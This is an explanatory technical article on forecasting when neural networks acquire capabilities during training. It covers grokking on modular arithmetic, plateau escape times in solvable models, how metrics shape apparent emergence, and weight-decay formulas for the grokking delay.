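# Predicting when a neural network will acquire a capability during training

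## What would it mean to predict a capability transition before it happens?

A neural network often does no better than chance at a task for thousands of training steps, then learns to do it well within a short stretch of training. That stretch is called a capability transition, and the flat period before it is called a plateau. Predicting a transition means stating, while the network still fails at the task, that it will learn the task and roughly when in training this will happen.

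Developers have reason to want such forecasts because a dangerous ability that arrived suddenly could leave them no time to prepare. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers do not program particular abilities into a language model and that they test for them only after training.

### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which start out random. A training program feeds examples through the network, compares the outputs with the right answers and computes the loss, a number that falls as the network assigns more probability to the right answers. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each update of the weights is a training step, and a training run consists of thousands or millions of steps.

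The batch is the set of examples used for a single step. The learning rate sets how far the weights move in that step. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so only weights that keep helping the network fit the training data stay large. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a given step, which researchers can use later to measure things they did not measure during the run. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can learn the same thing at different times.

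Researchers also keep some examples out of training. Accuracy on these test examples shows whether the network has learned a general method or only memorized its training examples.

### A network that learns late

The standard laboratory case is addition on a clock face. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a clock with 113 hours. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. Each number is entered as an unrelated symbol, and nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. There are 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained on 30% of them and tested on the rest. Their network was a one-layer transformer, the same kind of network used in current language models but far smaller. The learning rate was 0.001 and the weight decay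 was 1. Every batch contained all the training pairs, so each step was one full pass through the training data, or epoch.

The network soon memorized the training pairs, answering all of them correctly but nearly every test pair wrongly. Then, after around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy rose to nearly 100% for all five seeds that the researchers plotted. This late generalization is known as grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*. In their best-known example, which is more extreme, a network learning division modulo 97 fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed close to 1,000,000 to do as well on the held-out examples.

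Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network had learned (it turns numbers into rotations around a circle and adds the angles) and looked for that method in earlier checkpoints. Up to epoch 1,400 the network only memorized. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 the rotation method developed steadily while test loss stayed flat. From 9,400 to 14,000 weight decay removed the memorized answers, and test loss finally dropped. So there was a change to detect thousands of epochs before the drop. A quantity that changes steadily while visible performance does not is called a progress measure.

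These measures could not have been used to forecast the transition, however, because they rely on five frequencies of rotation that the researchers read off the finished network. Nobody at epoch 5,000 could have known which five to look for. Nanda and colleagues write that they have no general way to predict when the transition will happen.

The example is also unusual. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains networks on only 20% of the pairs of a 97-hour clock because networks trained on a larger share generalize without the delay. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that grokking is mostly confined to small algorithmic datasets and is not a problem for people who train large models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025, since updated) describes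 an exception, in which Abramov and colleagues produced delayed generalization on multi-step questions about real-world facts, though only after enlarging the set of facts. Modular addition is best used as a first test of a forecasting method. A method that fails on it is unlikely to work on anything larger, but success on such an easy case is only weak evidence that the method will work elsewhere.

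### Whether, when and which

Predicting a capability transition can mean predicting whether it will happen, when it will happen, or which capability the network will gain. A method can predict one of these well and be useless for the others.

Even in modular arithmetic, it is uncertain whether a network will generalize at all. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalize without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights. Power and colleagues' network only memorized its training examples for a more complicated formula, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when it trained on 95% of all the equations. But this shows only that the network did not generalize before the run ended. Their network for modular division, trained without weight decay, did generalize, close to step 1,000,000. If they had stopped at step 100,000, they would have recorded a failure to generalize.

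Predicting when a network will acquire a capability means predicting the onset, the first training step at which performance passes a stated threshold and stays above it. Most research on forecasting concerns this step.

The question of which capability to predict hardly arises for a network trained on clock arithmetic, because the researcher chooses the ability in advance. A language model learns thousands of things from the same text, and learning any one of them may barely change its overall loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of in-context learning, the use of earlier text in a passage to predict later text better. Olsson and colleagues (2022) measured it as the loss at the 500th token (a word or piece of a word) minus the loss at the 50th. That score changes abruptly within a narrow window of training, while the overall loss curve shows a small bump, so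 someone had to think of the score before the change could be seen clearly.

A forecast can draw on a run's settings, signals from inside the run, or evidence from other runs and smaller models. Settings such as the learning rate and training set size are known before the first step, and some researchers have fitted formulas that predict the grokking delay from them. Such a formula predicts the same onset for every run with the same settings. But in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small networks that differed only in their seed, and the onset of one ability ranged from step 5,650 to step 7,400. Signals inside the run can distinguish such networks, but they aren't available until training has started. Other runs and smaller models help only to the extent that the new run resembles them.

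### Training time and model scale

Much of the public argument about sudden abilities is about differences between models, not changes during one model's training. In 2022, Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The usual example is three-digit addition, for which Berti and colleagues cite accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Each figure comes from a separate, finished model, so we can't tell from them whether the largest model learned to add abruptly or gradually during its own training.

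An ability's emergence point is the model scale at which performance first rises above chance. Forecasting this point means predicting whether the next, larger model will have the ability, while forecasting during training means predicting the step at which the current model will acquire it.

The two axes are connected, though. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, tested checkpoints throughout training, and plotted the scores against the training loss at each checkpoint. The points from all three models fell on the same curve, so a small model late in training performed like a large model early in training if their losses matched. This suggests that size matters mainly because a bigger model reaches a given loss sooner, or reaches a loss that a smaller one never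 does. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied five sizes of the public Pythia language models, with ten seeds each, and found that abilities appear sharply and at random moments in training. A single run per size can therefore make the scale axis look more orderly, or more abrupt, than it is.

### How the measurement moves the date

The measured onset of a capability depends on the accuracy threshold used to define it. In Power and colleagues' division run, there was very little sign of generalization before step 100,000, and test accuracy was close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Thresholds of 5% and 99% could therefore give onsets hundreds of thousands of steps apart for the same network. An onset measured from saved checkpoints also can't be dated more precisely than the spacing between them, which is 1,000 steps for most of a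 Pythia run.

The choice of metric can matter even more. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many sudden abilities are products of all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. If the tokens are independent (they are not quite, as the paper concedes), the chance of an entirely correct answer is

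accuracy ≈ p^L.

Suppose an answer is five tokens long and p, the probability of getting each token right, rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. Accuracy on the whole answer goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so a chart of accuracy bends sharply upward even though the model has improved steadily. Multiple-choice scoring can produce an even sharper jump. On a question with two options, the probability of the right one can rise from 0.10 to 0.49 without changing the score, and a further rise to 0.51 gives full marks. A small test set can also hide early progress, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.3% will usually score zero on a hundred questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that averaging over easy and hard questions can make a threshold appear that neither group shows separately.

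Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic by OpenAI's GPT-3 models. When they gave partial credit by counting how many tokens of an answer needed correcting, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. They also found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks. They said they were not claiming that real jumps never occur.

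When a capability appears to emerge during training depends on how it is measured. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers on eight tasks, including sorting and multiplication, and defined the onset of a capability as 50% accuracy held for three consecutive checkpoints. The log probability of the correct answer passed the midpoint of its range 3 to 15 times earlier. Accuracy at that point was typically between 0% and 15%, so the model was improving but still could not do the task.

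Several results since 2023 show that the choice of metric does not fully explain abrupt transitions. In the experiments of Du and colleagues, four exam and mathematics benchmarks stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2, and on the two that they rescored, the probability of the right choice followed the same course as accuracy. The change of metric did not remove the flat stretch, though performance climbed gradually after it. The flat stretch is the harder part for a forecaster because it offers no trend to extend. Berti and colleagues report two further cases. Gu and colleagues (2025) found sharp transitions in the learning of facts when they measured loss itself, and Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that runs with different seeds split into a group that succeeds and a group that fails, even under a continuous score. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026)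 reports that language models swing back and forth between ways of generalizing as they train, even when answers are scored by probability instead of as right or wrong.

Sun and Wang (2025), discussed in the survey by Berti and colleagues, looked at thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transitions. But their sample pools many model families, which would smooth out a jump that happens at a different model size in each family.

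Grokking is a mixed case. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite work that attributes much of its dramatic appearance to the use of accuracy as the metric. Yet in the division run, the test loss, a continuous measure, got worse from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it improved, so it would have misled anyone watching it for most of the run. The choice of metric therefore explains many reported jumps, but not all of them. A smooth metric also helps a forecaster only if someone chooses it beforehand, and CSET observes that researchers devised the partial-credit scores after they had seen the jumps.

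### What a forecast has to do

Howe criticizes the earlier literature for offering warning signs but never scoring them as forecasts. Howe's proposed rules come from experiments on small networks, but they are ordinary good practice in any field that forecasts.

A forecast has to precede the event, and both the forecast and the definition of the event can use only information available at the time. Howe at first defined onset as the point where the score reached half of the run's best, which is unknown until the run ends. A single outlier late in a run could also distort this measure. Fixed thresholds later replaced it.

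A rule for predicting onsets has to be tested on held-out runs, which were not used to fit it, because a formula with enough adjustable constants can match almost any set of onsets its author has already seen.

The score has to count both misses, where a transition comes without warning, and false alarms, where a warning comes without a transition. Measuring false alarms requires runs in which the model never acquires the ability, and these are scarce. Howe created some deliberately, for instance by removing from the training data the repetition that the ability depends on. There is also a tradeoff between the two kinds of error. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports a grokking detector that warns earlier but raises more false alarms when its alarm threshold is lowered. The held-out test had 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not, so one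 false alarm changes the false-alarm rate by about eight percentage points.

Finally, the forecast has to beat a simple baseline, such as the typical onset in earlier runs or a reading of the loss curve. Howe compared an internal signal with the best loss threshold chosen in hindsight. Both put the runs in almost exactly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be perfect). The median lead time, the gap between signal and onset, was 975 steps for the internal signal but only 50 for the loss threshold, which amounts to noticing the transition as it happens.

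The fact that a signal appears before a capability can mean little. In a hypothetical example, a researcher trains five networks on the same task for up to 50,000 steps each and records the step at which each of two internal signals appears.

| Run | Signal A | Signal B | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3,300 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 900 | 7,300 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 23,000 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 12,500 | 16,000 |
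| 5 | 1,050 | none | none |

Signal A precedes every transition by at least 3,000 steps. To turn it into a forecast, the researcher takes the median lead time in runs 1 to 3, which is 8,100 steps, and adds it to the step at which the signal appears in run 4. The forecast is step 9,100 and the onset is step 16,000, an error of 6,900. Guessing the median onset of the first three runs, step 9,000, gives an error of 7,000, so measuring the signal improves the forecast by only 100 steps. In run 5 the signal gives a false alarm. Signal A appears around step 1,000 whatever happens afterwards, so it is almost useless for predicting when a transition will occur.

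Signal B appears much later. In the first three runs, the onset came at 1.21, 1.23 and 1.30 times the step at which the signal appeared. For run 4, the middle ratio predicts an onset at step 15,400. This is 600 steps too early, but the prediction is available 3,500 steps before the onset. Signal B raises no alarm in run 5. Two held-out runs are far too few to show that Signal B is reliable, but it is at least the kind of signal that could predict a transition in advance.

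Signal A has a real counterpart in RankMe, a measure of how many directions a network's internal representations use. Billa found that RankMe fell sharply within the first 1,000 steps on every task. The networks learned the hard tasks later, one of them as late as step 56,000, so the fall preceded all of them. Among those hard tasks, the depth of the fall was no better than chance at predicting which the network would learn first. The networks eventually learned 142 of the 144 combinations of task, difficulty and model size, so there were almost no failures on which to test the signal for false alarms.

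## Can the length of a plateau be calculated in models simple enough to solve?

For a few very small models, researchers can solve the equations of training, and the solution includes the escape time, which is how long the model takes to leave a plateau. This works because some useful quantity keeps growing during the plateau. It grows slowly because its growth rate is proportional to its size, which starts out tiny.

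### Two weights multiplied together

The smallest example is a network with two weights, a and b. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right answer is the input times a fixed number s. Training has to bring the product ab from near zero up to s. The loss is ½(s − ab)². Its slope with respect to each weight has the other weight as a factor, so both weights change slowly while they are tiny.

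Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, treat training as continuous and start the two weights at the same value. The product u = ab then follows

τ · du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. While u is far below s, the bracket is roughly s, and u grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ. The time it takes to go from u₀ to u₁ is

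t = (τ/2s) · ln[ u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁)) ].

If s is 1 and the product starts at one millionth, it takes 5.8τ to reach 0.1 and another 2.2τ to reach 0.9. At a learning rate of 0.001, that is about 5,800 steps of apparent stagnation, followed by about 2,200 steps in which the network does most of its learning.

The growth rate matters far more to this forecast than the starting size does. Halving s roughly doubles the wait. The starting size appears only inside the logarithm, so a start a thousand times larger, at one thousandth, still leaves a wait of 2.4τ. A forecaster who misjudged the starting size by a factor of two would be wrong by only 0.35τ. (A network that started at exactly zero would never leave.)

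### More patterns and more layers

Saxe and colleagues were interested in larger networks of the same kind, called deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights and no nonlinear operation between them. They split the relation between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, each with its own strength s. With one hidden layer, each pattern behaves like the pair of weights above. To grow from a small value δ to within δ of its final strength, it takes about

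t ≈ (τ/s) · ln(s/δ).

Strong patterns are therefore learned first, and a researcher could compute their strengths from the data before training begins. The derivation assumes uncorrelated inputs and starting weights chosen so that the patterns do not interfere with one another. Saxe and colleagues also tried ordinary small random weights, on a task with 32 inputs that each had 1,000 features. The formula still approximated the learning curves reasonably well, even for a network with a nonlinear hidden layer, though they warn that the result for the nonlinear network probably depends on the task.

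With a third weight, the slope for each weight contains the product of the other two, so a weight grows at a rate proportional to its own square. If s is 1 and every weight starts at 0.01, two weights take 4.6τ to get halfway to the target, and three take about 100τ. Halving the starting weights adds 0.7τ with two weights and another 100τ with three. With three or more layers, a forecaster therefore has to know the starting size of the weights accurately.

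A linear network with a single layer has no plateau. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies such a network, whose distance from the right answer shrinks by the same fraction at every step. The paper gives an exact formula for the critical time when the learned pattern first stands out from the random noise in the weights. For a step size of 0.01, a weight matrix with half as many outputs as inputs, and starting weights of standard size, the formula gives step 61. By then the loss has already fallen by about 70%. The time of an internal transition can therefore be calculated exactly even when performance doesn't change suddenly.

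### Learning which token matters

Transformers contain an operation called attention, which takes a weighted average of the tokens in a passage. At the start of training the weights are nearly equal, so in a passage of 512 tokens the one that matters gets about 1/512 of the weight. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) built a model small enough that they could calculate how long attention should take to concentrate on a single token.

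In their task, each sequence consists of T random vectors of d numbers each. The right answer is the last vector multiplied by a fixed matrix W\*. The model has one attention score for each position and its own matrix W. It averages the vectors according to the scores and multiplies the result by W. So it has to learn both which vector to use and which matrix to multiply it by. As with a and b, progress on either is slow until the other has improved.

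Under some simplifying assumptions, two numbers describe the whole model. The first, w, measures how far W has moved towards W\*. It starts at 0 and equals √d when the two matrices match. The second, Δa, is the lead of the last position's score over the others, and it also starts at 0. The share of attention on the last vector is

α = 1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−Δa)),

which starts at 1/T. The two numbers then change as follows:

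dw/dt = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w / (d(T − 1))

dΔa/dt = α(1 − α) · [ w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w² / (d(T − 1)) ]

In each equation, the first term comes from the relevant vector and the second from the noise of all the others. Every term in the second equation contains w, so attention cannot change until W has begun to align. After that, better alignment makes attention increase faster, and more attention speeds up alignment.

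Close to the start, the equations reduce to

dw/dt ≈ (1 + Δa)/(√d·T) and dΔa/dt ≈ w/(√d·T).

Both quantities soon grow exponentially at the rate 1/(√d·T). The improvement in the loss depends on their product, so it grows twice as fast. Solving for the time at which the loss has fallen by a fraction ε gives

escape time ≈ (√d·T/2) · ln(ε·√d·T).

Take T = 512, d = 64 and ε = 0.8, which means waiting until the loss has fallen by 80%. Then √d·T is 4,096, and the escape time is 2,048 × ln(3,277), or about 16,600 units. At a learning rate of 1, a unit is one training step. If the relevant vector appears four times in each sequence, T/4 replaces T and the result is about 3,400. Most of that reduction comes from the growth rate, which is four times higher. (The derivation in the paper's appendix has an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm, which would raise the first figure to 18,000.)

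These figures are too high, however. Zucchet and colleagues also simulated the model and fitted a power law to the measured plateaus:

plateau length = 1.51 · d^0.49 · T^0.99 · B^−0.99,

where B is the number of times the relevant vector appears. For the same two cases this gives about 5,600 and 1,400. The formula has the dependence on d and T nearly right and the length itself wrong by a factor of three.

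The likely reason is that the simplified equations hold only near the start, and an 80% fall in the loss is a long way from there. At 16,600 units they put Δa at about 28, although a lead of 6.2 is already enough to give the last vector half of the attention. Attention depends exponentially on Δa, so the real feedback is much faster than the simplified version. Zucchet and colleagues do not pursue this, but the correction is short. If the exponential stays in and only the other small terms go, Δa equals w²/2 and the escape time becomes

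√(π/2) · √d · T,

or about 5,100 units, within 10% of the fitted value. The logarithm has disappeared too, which agrees with fitted exponents so close to ½ and 1.

Repetition across sequences also shortens the plateau. Suppose the last vector is one fixed vector with probability p. The model quickly learns the right output for that vector, so attention starts to move sooner, which helps the model learn the remaining directions. The predicted plateau is proportional to √d·T/√(p²d + (1 − p)²), so with d = 64 and p = ½ it is about a quarter as long as without this repetition. This law also fitted the simulations well. The gain is temporary because later learning is slower.

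### The same task in a real transformer

Zucchet and colleagues then trained a standard transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer (a head is one separate attention operation). They moved the relevant token to a random position in each sequence and added a feature that marked it. They trained with Adam, a method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight and is the usual choice for transformers. Plateaus and sharp drops appeared again, and a power law again fitted their timing, but with different exponents:

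plateau length = 0.76 · d^1.29 · T^0.80 · B^−0.80.

Further experiments showed how much the exponents depend on details of the set-up. In the table, SGD means plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses one learning rate for all weights.

| Model and training | Exponent for d | Exponent for T |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable model | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Transformer, two layers, four heads, Adam | 1.29 | 0.80 |
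| Transformer, one layer, one head, Adam | 1.31 | 0.57 |
| Transformer, one layer, one head, SGD | 1.44 | 1.07 |
| Transformer, relevant token marked and in a fixed position | 1.22 | 0.29 |

This is a serious problem for anyone applying the formula to another network. Suppose a researcher measures one plateau in the two-layer transformer, then uses the solvable model's exponents to predict the plateau for vectors eight times as long. The predicted plateau is 2.8 times as long as the measured one, but the transformer's own law gives 14.6 times, so the forecast is too early by a factor of five. For sequences eight times as long, the forecast is too late by a factor of about 1.5.

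Some qualitative predictions still hold. Longer sequences and larger vectors delay the transition in every version, and repetition brings it forward. Four appearances of the relevant token cut the plateau to about a third of its length in the transformer and to a quarter in the solvable model. The fit uses only the ratio T/B, which forces the exponents for T and B to match, so they don't separately confirm the theory. For repetition across sequences, no power law fitted the transformer's plateaus.

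The fits are very close (the two-layer law accounts for 99.5% of the variation in the logarithm of plateau length), but Zucchet and colleagues report no test on held-out runs. Some of the hardest runs were also still on the plateau when training stopped, which was at 50,000 steps in one set of experiments. The natural next test would be to fit the exponents on small, quick versions of a task, keep the architecture and optimizer fixed, and predict the plateau lengths of the slow versions before running them.

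### Hidden units that start out alike

Another kind of plateau arises when the units of a network must become different from one another. *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (Saad and Solla, 1995) analyzes a "student" network trained on the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network. Each has a layer of hidden units, which compute weighted sums of the inputs and pass them through an S-shaped function. In the simplest case, both networks have K hidden units, and each student unit must end up matching a different teacher unit.

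Early in training, though, every student unit comes to resemble all the teacher units equally, and the error stops falling. Only tiny differences left over from the random starting weights favor one pairing of units over another. These differences grow exponentially, and the plateau ends when they become large. The time constant, in which a difference grows by a factor of about 2.7, is

(π/2K) · (2K − 1)^(1/2) · (2K + 1)^(3/2),

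divided by the learning rate. Time here means the number of training examples per input of the network. For many hidden units the expression is close to 2πK, so a network with twice as many units takes about twice as long to leave.

With three units and a learning rate of 0.1, the time constant is about 217 examples per input. Saad and Solla started their simulation with overlaps between student and teacher of at most 10⁻¹². A difference of that size takes about 25 time constants, or 5,500 examples per input, to grow to 0.1. They estimate that ordinary random weights would give overlaps of about 1 divided by the square root of the number of inputs. Even with a million inputs, the difference would start at about 0.001 and take about 1,000 examples per input to reach 0.1. Much of the plateau's length in their simulation therefore came from starting with overlaps unusually close to equal.

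A plateau's dependence on width can come from how the output is scaled. Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, gave the student more hidden units than the teacher and found that the plateau's length was proportional to the student's width. Their scaling of the output also divides the effective learning rate by the width, and when they compensated for this, the curves for different widths coincided.

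This plateau may disappear with real data. Saad and Solla used inputs that vary equally in every direction, unlike images and text. Worschech and Rosenow (2024), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, let the variance differ between directions. As they increased the number of distinct variances, the plateau of a two-unit network became shorter and then vanished. *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2020) reports a similar effect and remarks that this kind of plateau seldom occurs in practice. A forecast that assumes equal variance could therefore predict a long plateau when none will occur.

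A forecast of a plateau's length could also be wrong if it ignored the training method. Inoue, Park and Okada found in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* that ordinary gradient descent takes longer when the teacher's units resemble one another. Natural gradient descent, which corrects each step for the way the weights jointly affect the output, had no plateau at low learning rates, however similar the units were.

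### When the first signal is very weak

In some tasks, a nearly random network gets such a weak training signal that its progress is slower than exponential. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, measure this weakness for tasks in which a model must find one hidden direction among d dimensions. The correlation m between the model's current direction and the hidden one is about 1/√d at a random start. When the average loss is written as a power series in m, the information exponent k is the power of the first term after the constant. The push towards the hidden direction is proportional to m^(k−1).

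If k = 1, the push is present from the start, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to d. If k = 2, the push is proportional to m, as in the two-weight network, and the number grows as d·log d. From k = 3 upwards, it grows as d^(k−1), ignoring logarithmic factors, so doubling d makes the search four times as long for k = 3 and eight times as long for k = 4. The search takes this long partly because m grows slowly and partly because the learning rate must be small to keep the noise in single examples from overwhelming the signal.

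Once m is no longer small, the rest of learning takes at most a number of examples proportional to d. For k = 3 and d = 1,000, this final phase uses very roughly one example in a thousand, and the search uses all the others. This explains why the plateau is long and ends abruptly.

The theorem of Ben Arous and colleagues covers training that keeps the length of the weight vector fixed and uses each example once. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves that ordinary stochastic gradient descent also needs roughly d^(k−1) steps when k is at least 2. Reusing examples can change the exponent. According to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025), training that reuses each batch, with the right settings, can learn any target that is a polynomial of one hidden direction from a number of examples roughly proportional to d. With the wrong settings,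 it again needs roughly d^(k−1) examples, which is d³ when k = 4.

Sparse parity is a related problem that looks harder. The input is a string of n bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones in k particular positions is odd or even. The network has to discover which positions matter. Someone who knew only k − 1 of the relevant bits could do no better than guess, so there is no partial signal to follow. With 50 bits, there are 19,600 possible sets of three positions and 230,300 sets of four.

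When there are several hidden directions, the length of the plateaus depends on the leap exponent of Abbe and colleagues, which Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) describe in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*. The leap exponent is the largest number of steps in complexity that a network must take at once. A parity of k bits requires a single leap of size k. If the answer also depended on the first bit alone and on the first two together, the network could learn the bits one at a time. By analogy with the information exponent, the training time for a single parity task should grow roughly as n^(k−1), where n is the number of input bits, though the theorem for one hidden direction does not establish this. Doubling n would then make a four-bit parity take about eight times as long to learn.

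Zhou and colleagues also return to the student and teacher, now with the number of hidden units K growing in proportion to the number of inputs. The student first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function. Its units begin to match individual teacher units only after a number of steps that grows as

K^r / (log K)^(r−2),

where r is the lowest power above 2 in a standard expansion of the units' S-shaped or other response function. If r is 3, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units delays this point about sevenfold. The result leaves out a constant factor, as the information-exponent results do. It can predict how much later the larger network will make the transition, but someone has to measure the smaller one first to turn that into a training step.

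## Can the delay before grokking be predicted from the training settings?

Grokking also involves a plateau, the delay between memorization and generalization. The best-tested formula for this delay uses the learning rate, the weight decay and the size of the network's weights. Its average error was about 18% on new runs of a small transformer. But the formula failed badly on a smaller task, and later experiments cast doubt on the threshold it assumes.

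### How weight decay sets the delay

With plain gradient descent and weight decay, each training step replaces the list of weights θ with

(1 − ηλ)θ − η · gradient,

where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Once the network has memorized its training examples, the training loss is close to zero and so is the gradient. Without the gradient, every weight shrinks by the fraction ηλ at each step. The squared norm V, which is the sum of the squares of all the weights, shrinks about twice as fast:

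V ≈ V_mem · e^(−2ηλt).

Here V_mem is the squared norm at memorization and t is the number of steps since then.

The rest of the argument is an assumption. Memorizing answers one by one takes larger weights than using a general method, so a network whose weights keep shrinking should at some point switch to the general method. If the switch comes when V reaches a threshold V\*, then

delay ≈ log(V_mem/V\*) / (2ηλ).

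Halving either the learning rate or the weight decay doubles the delay. The norm matters less because it appears only inside a logarithm, as the starting size of the weights did in the two-weight network.

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, V should fall to a fifth of its starting value in about 800 steps. Small transformers at these settings take nearly 3,000 steps to grok. In May 2026, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, dealt with this by adding a correction factor κ:

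delay ≈ log(V_mem/V\*) / (2κηλ).

The experiments used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the weights. In 39 runs of a one-layer transformer, log V fell at a median of 0.24 times the rate expected from weight decay alone, so κ is about 0.24. Both κ and V\* must be measured because the theory does not predict them.

κ is below 1 because Adam divides the gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so its steps stay large even when the gradient is tiny. These steps keep adding to the weights, and V levels off above zero. A straight line fitted to log V while it levels off has too shallow a slope. When Truong and colleagues allowed for the levelling-off, the rate for the one-layer transformer rose to 0.55 of the expected value, so κ partly reflects how they fitted the line. It also depends on the architecture. Two versions of a two-layer transformer, which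 differed mainly in normalization and in whether the layers had constant offsets, had κ values of 0.37 and 0.18.

### Testing the formula on new runs

Truong and colleagues set the two constants using ten runs on the 97-hour clock, all with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. They set κ to 0.252, the median across those runs, and V\* to 2,501, the median V when test accuracy first reached 50%. They then predicted the delay in 46 held-out runs with other settings. They measured the delay from when accuracy reached 99% on the training examples to when it reached 99% on the test examples.

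In 26 of these runs, only the learning rate or the weight decay differed from the calibration setting. The delays varied 41-fold, and the formula's mean error was 17.7%. Grokking times varied by about 20% between seeds even when the settings were identical, so a formula that ignores the seed could hardly do better. Adding eight runs of a network without attention raised the error to 18.0%, but four of the ten calibration runs had used that same network, so this did not test the formula on a new architecture. Adding 12 runs on clocks of other sizes raised the error to 23.3%.

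Here is one prediction in full. On an 89-hour clock, V_mem was about 11,490. The predicted delay is

log(11,490/2,501) / (2 × 0.252 × 0.001 × 1) = 1.525/0.000504,

or about 3,030 steps. The median run grokked at step 2,900, counted from the start of training.

The settings alone aren't enough to make this prediction, because V_mem is unknown until the network has memorized its training examples. This delays the forecast only slightly. At the calibration settings, the network memorized them by about step 200 and grokked around step 3,000, so the forecast was available with over 90% of the wait remaining.

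The norm may not be necessary for forecasting runs like these. A forecaster could take the 3,000 steps at the calibration settings and assume only that grokking time is inversely proportional to ηλ. For the nine combinations of settings in the 26 runs, these forecasts differ from the median grokking times by about 23% on average. The full formula's error is lower, at 17.7%, but most of its accuracy comes from η and λ, which the researcher chose before training began.

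The norm should matter more when the task changes, and the formula does worst in that case. The table shows the same calculation for the other four clocks.

| Hours on the clock | V_mem | Predicted delay | Median step of grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 7,290 | 2,120 | 8,100 |
| 67 | 8,930 | 2,530 | 4,800 |
| 89 | 11,490 | 3,030 | 2,900 |
| 113 | 14,140 | 3,440 | 2,600 |

The formula predicts longer delays on larger clocks, but the real delays were shorter. It works on the 89-hour clock because the predicted and real trends cross near the size used to calibrate it.

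Truong and colleagues attribute these errors to the threshold, which they found was lower on small clocks. On the 53-hour clock it was 1,203. Using that value raises the prediction to about 3,580 steps, still less than half the real figure. They also suggest making V\* a fixed fraction of V_mem, since the ratio was fairly stable (about 0.195 for the one-layer transformer). But then the logarithm becomes a constant, and for a given κ the formula predicts the same delay on every clock. Something else about the small clocks must slow grokking down. One difference is that they have fewer training pairs, about 1,120 on the 53-hour clock compared with 3,760 on the 97-hour one.

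The formula's accuracy also depended on which test accuracy counted as the onset. In one of the two-layer transformers, all 29 seeds analyzed reached 95% test accuracy between steps 2,040 and 4,240. Twenty reached 99% soon afterwards. The other nine reached it between steps 5,700 and 46,880, because V fell too far and then grew back while accuracy stayed just below 99%. The formula describes only the fall in V, so it can't predict this extra wait. With 95% as the target and the constants refitted on the other 20 seeds, its mean error on these nine was 15.5%.

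### Where the formula breaks down

Two months earlier, much the same team had varied the weight decay over a wider range. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, trained a one-layer transformer on the 97-hour clock with ten seeds for each value. To check the formula they computed

delay × λ / log(V_mem/V_post),

where V_post is the squared norm after grokking. If the formula is right, this number should be the same for every weight decay.

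| Weight decay | Networks that grokked | Mean step of grokking | Supposed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | none | none |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | none | none |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 447 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 434 |
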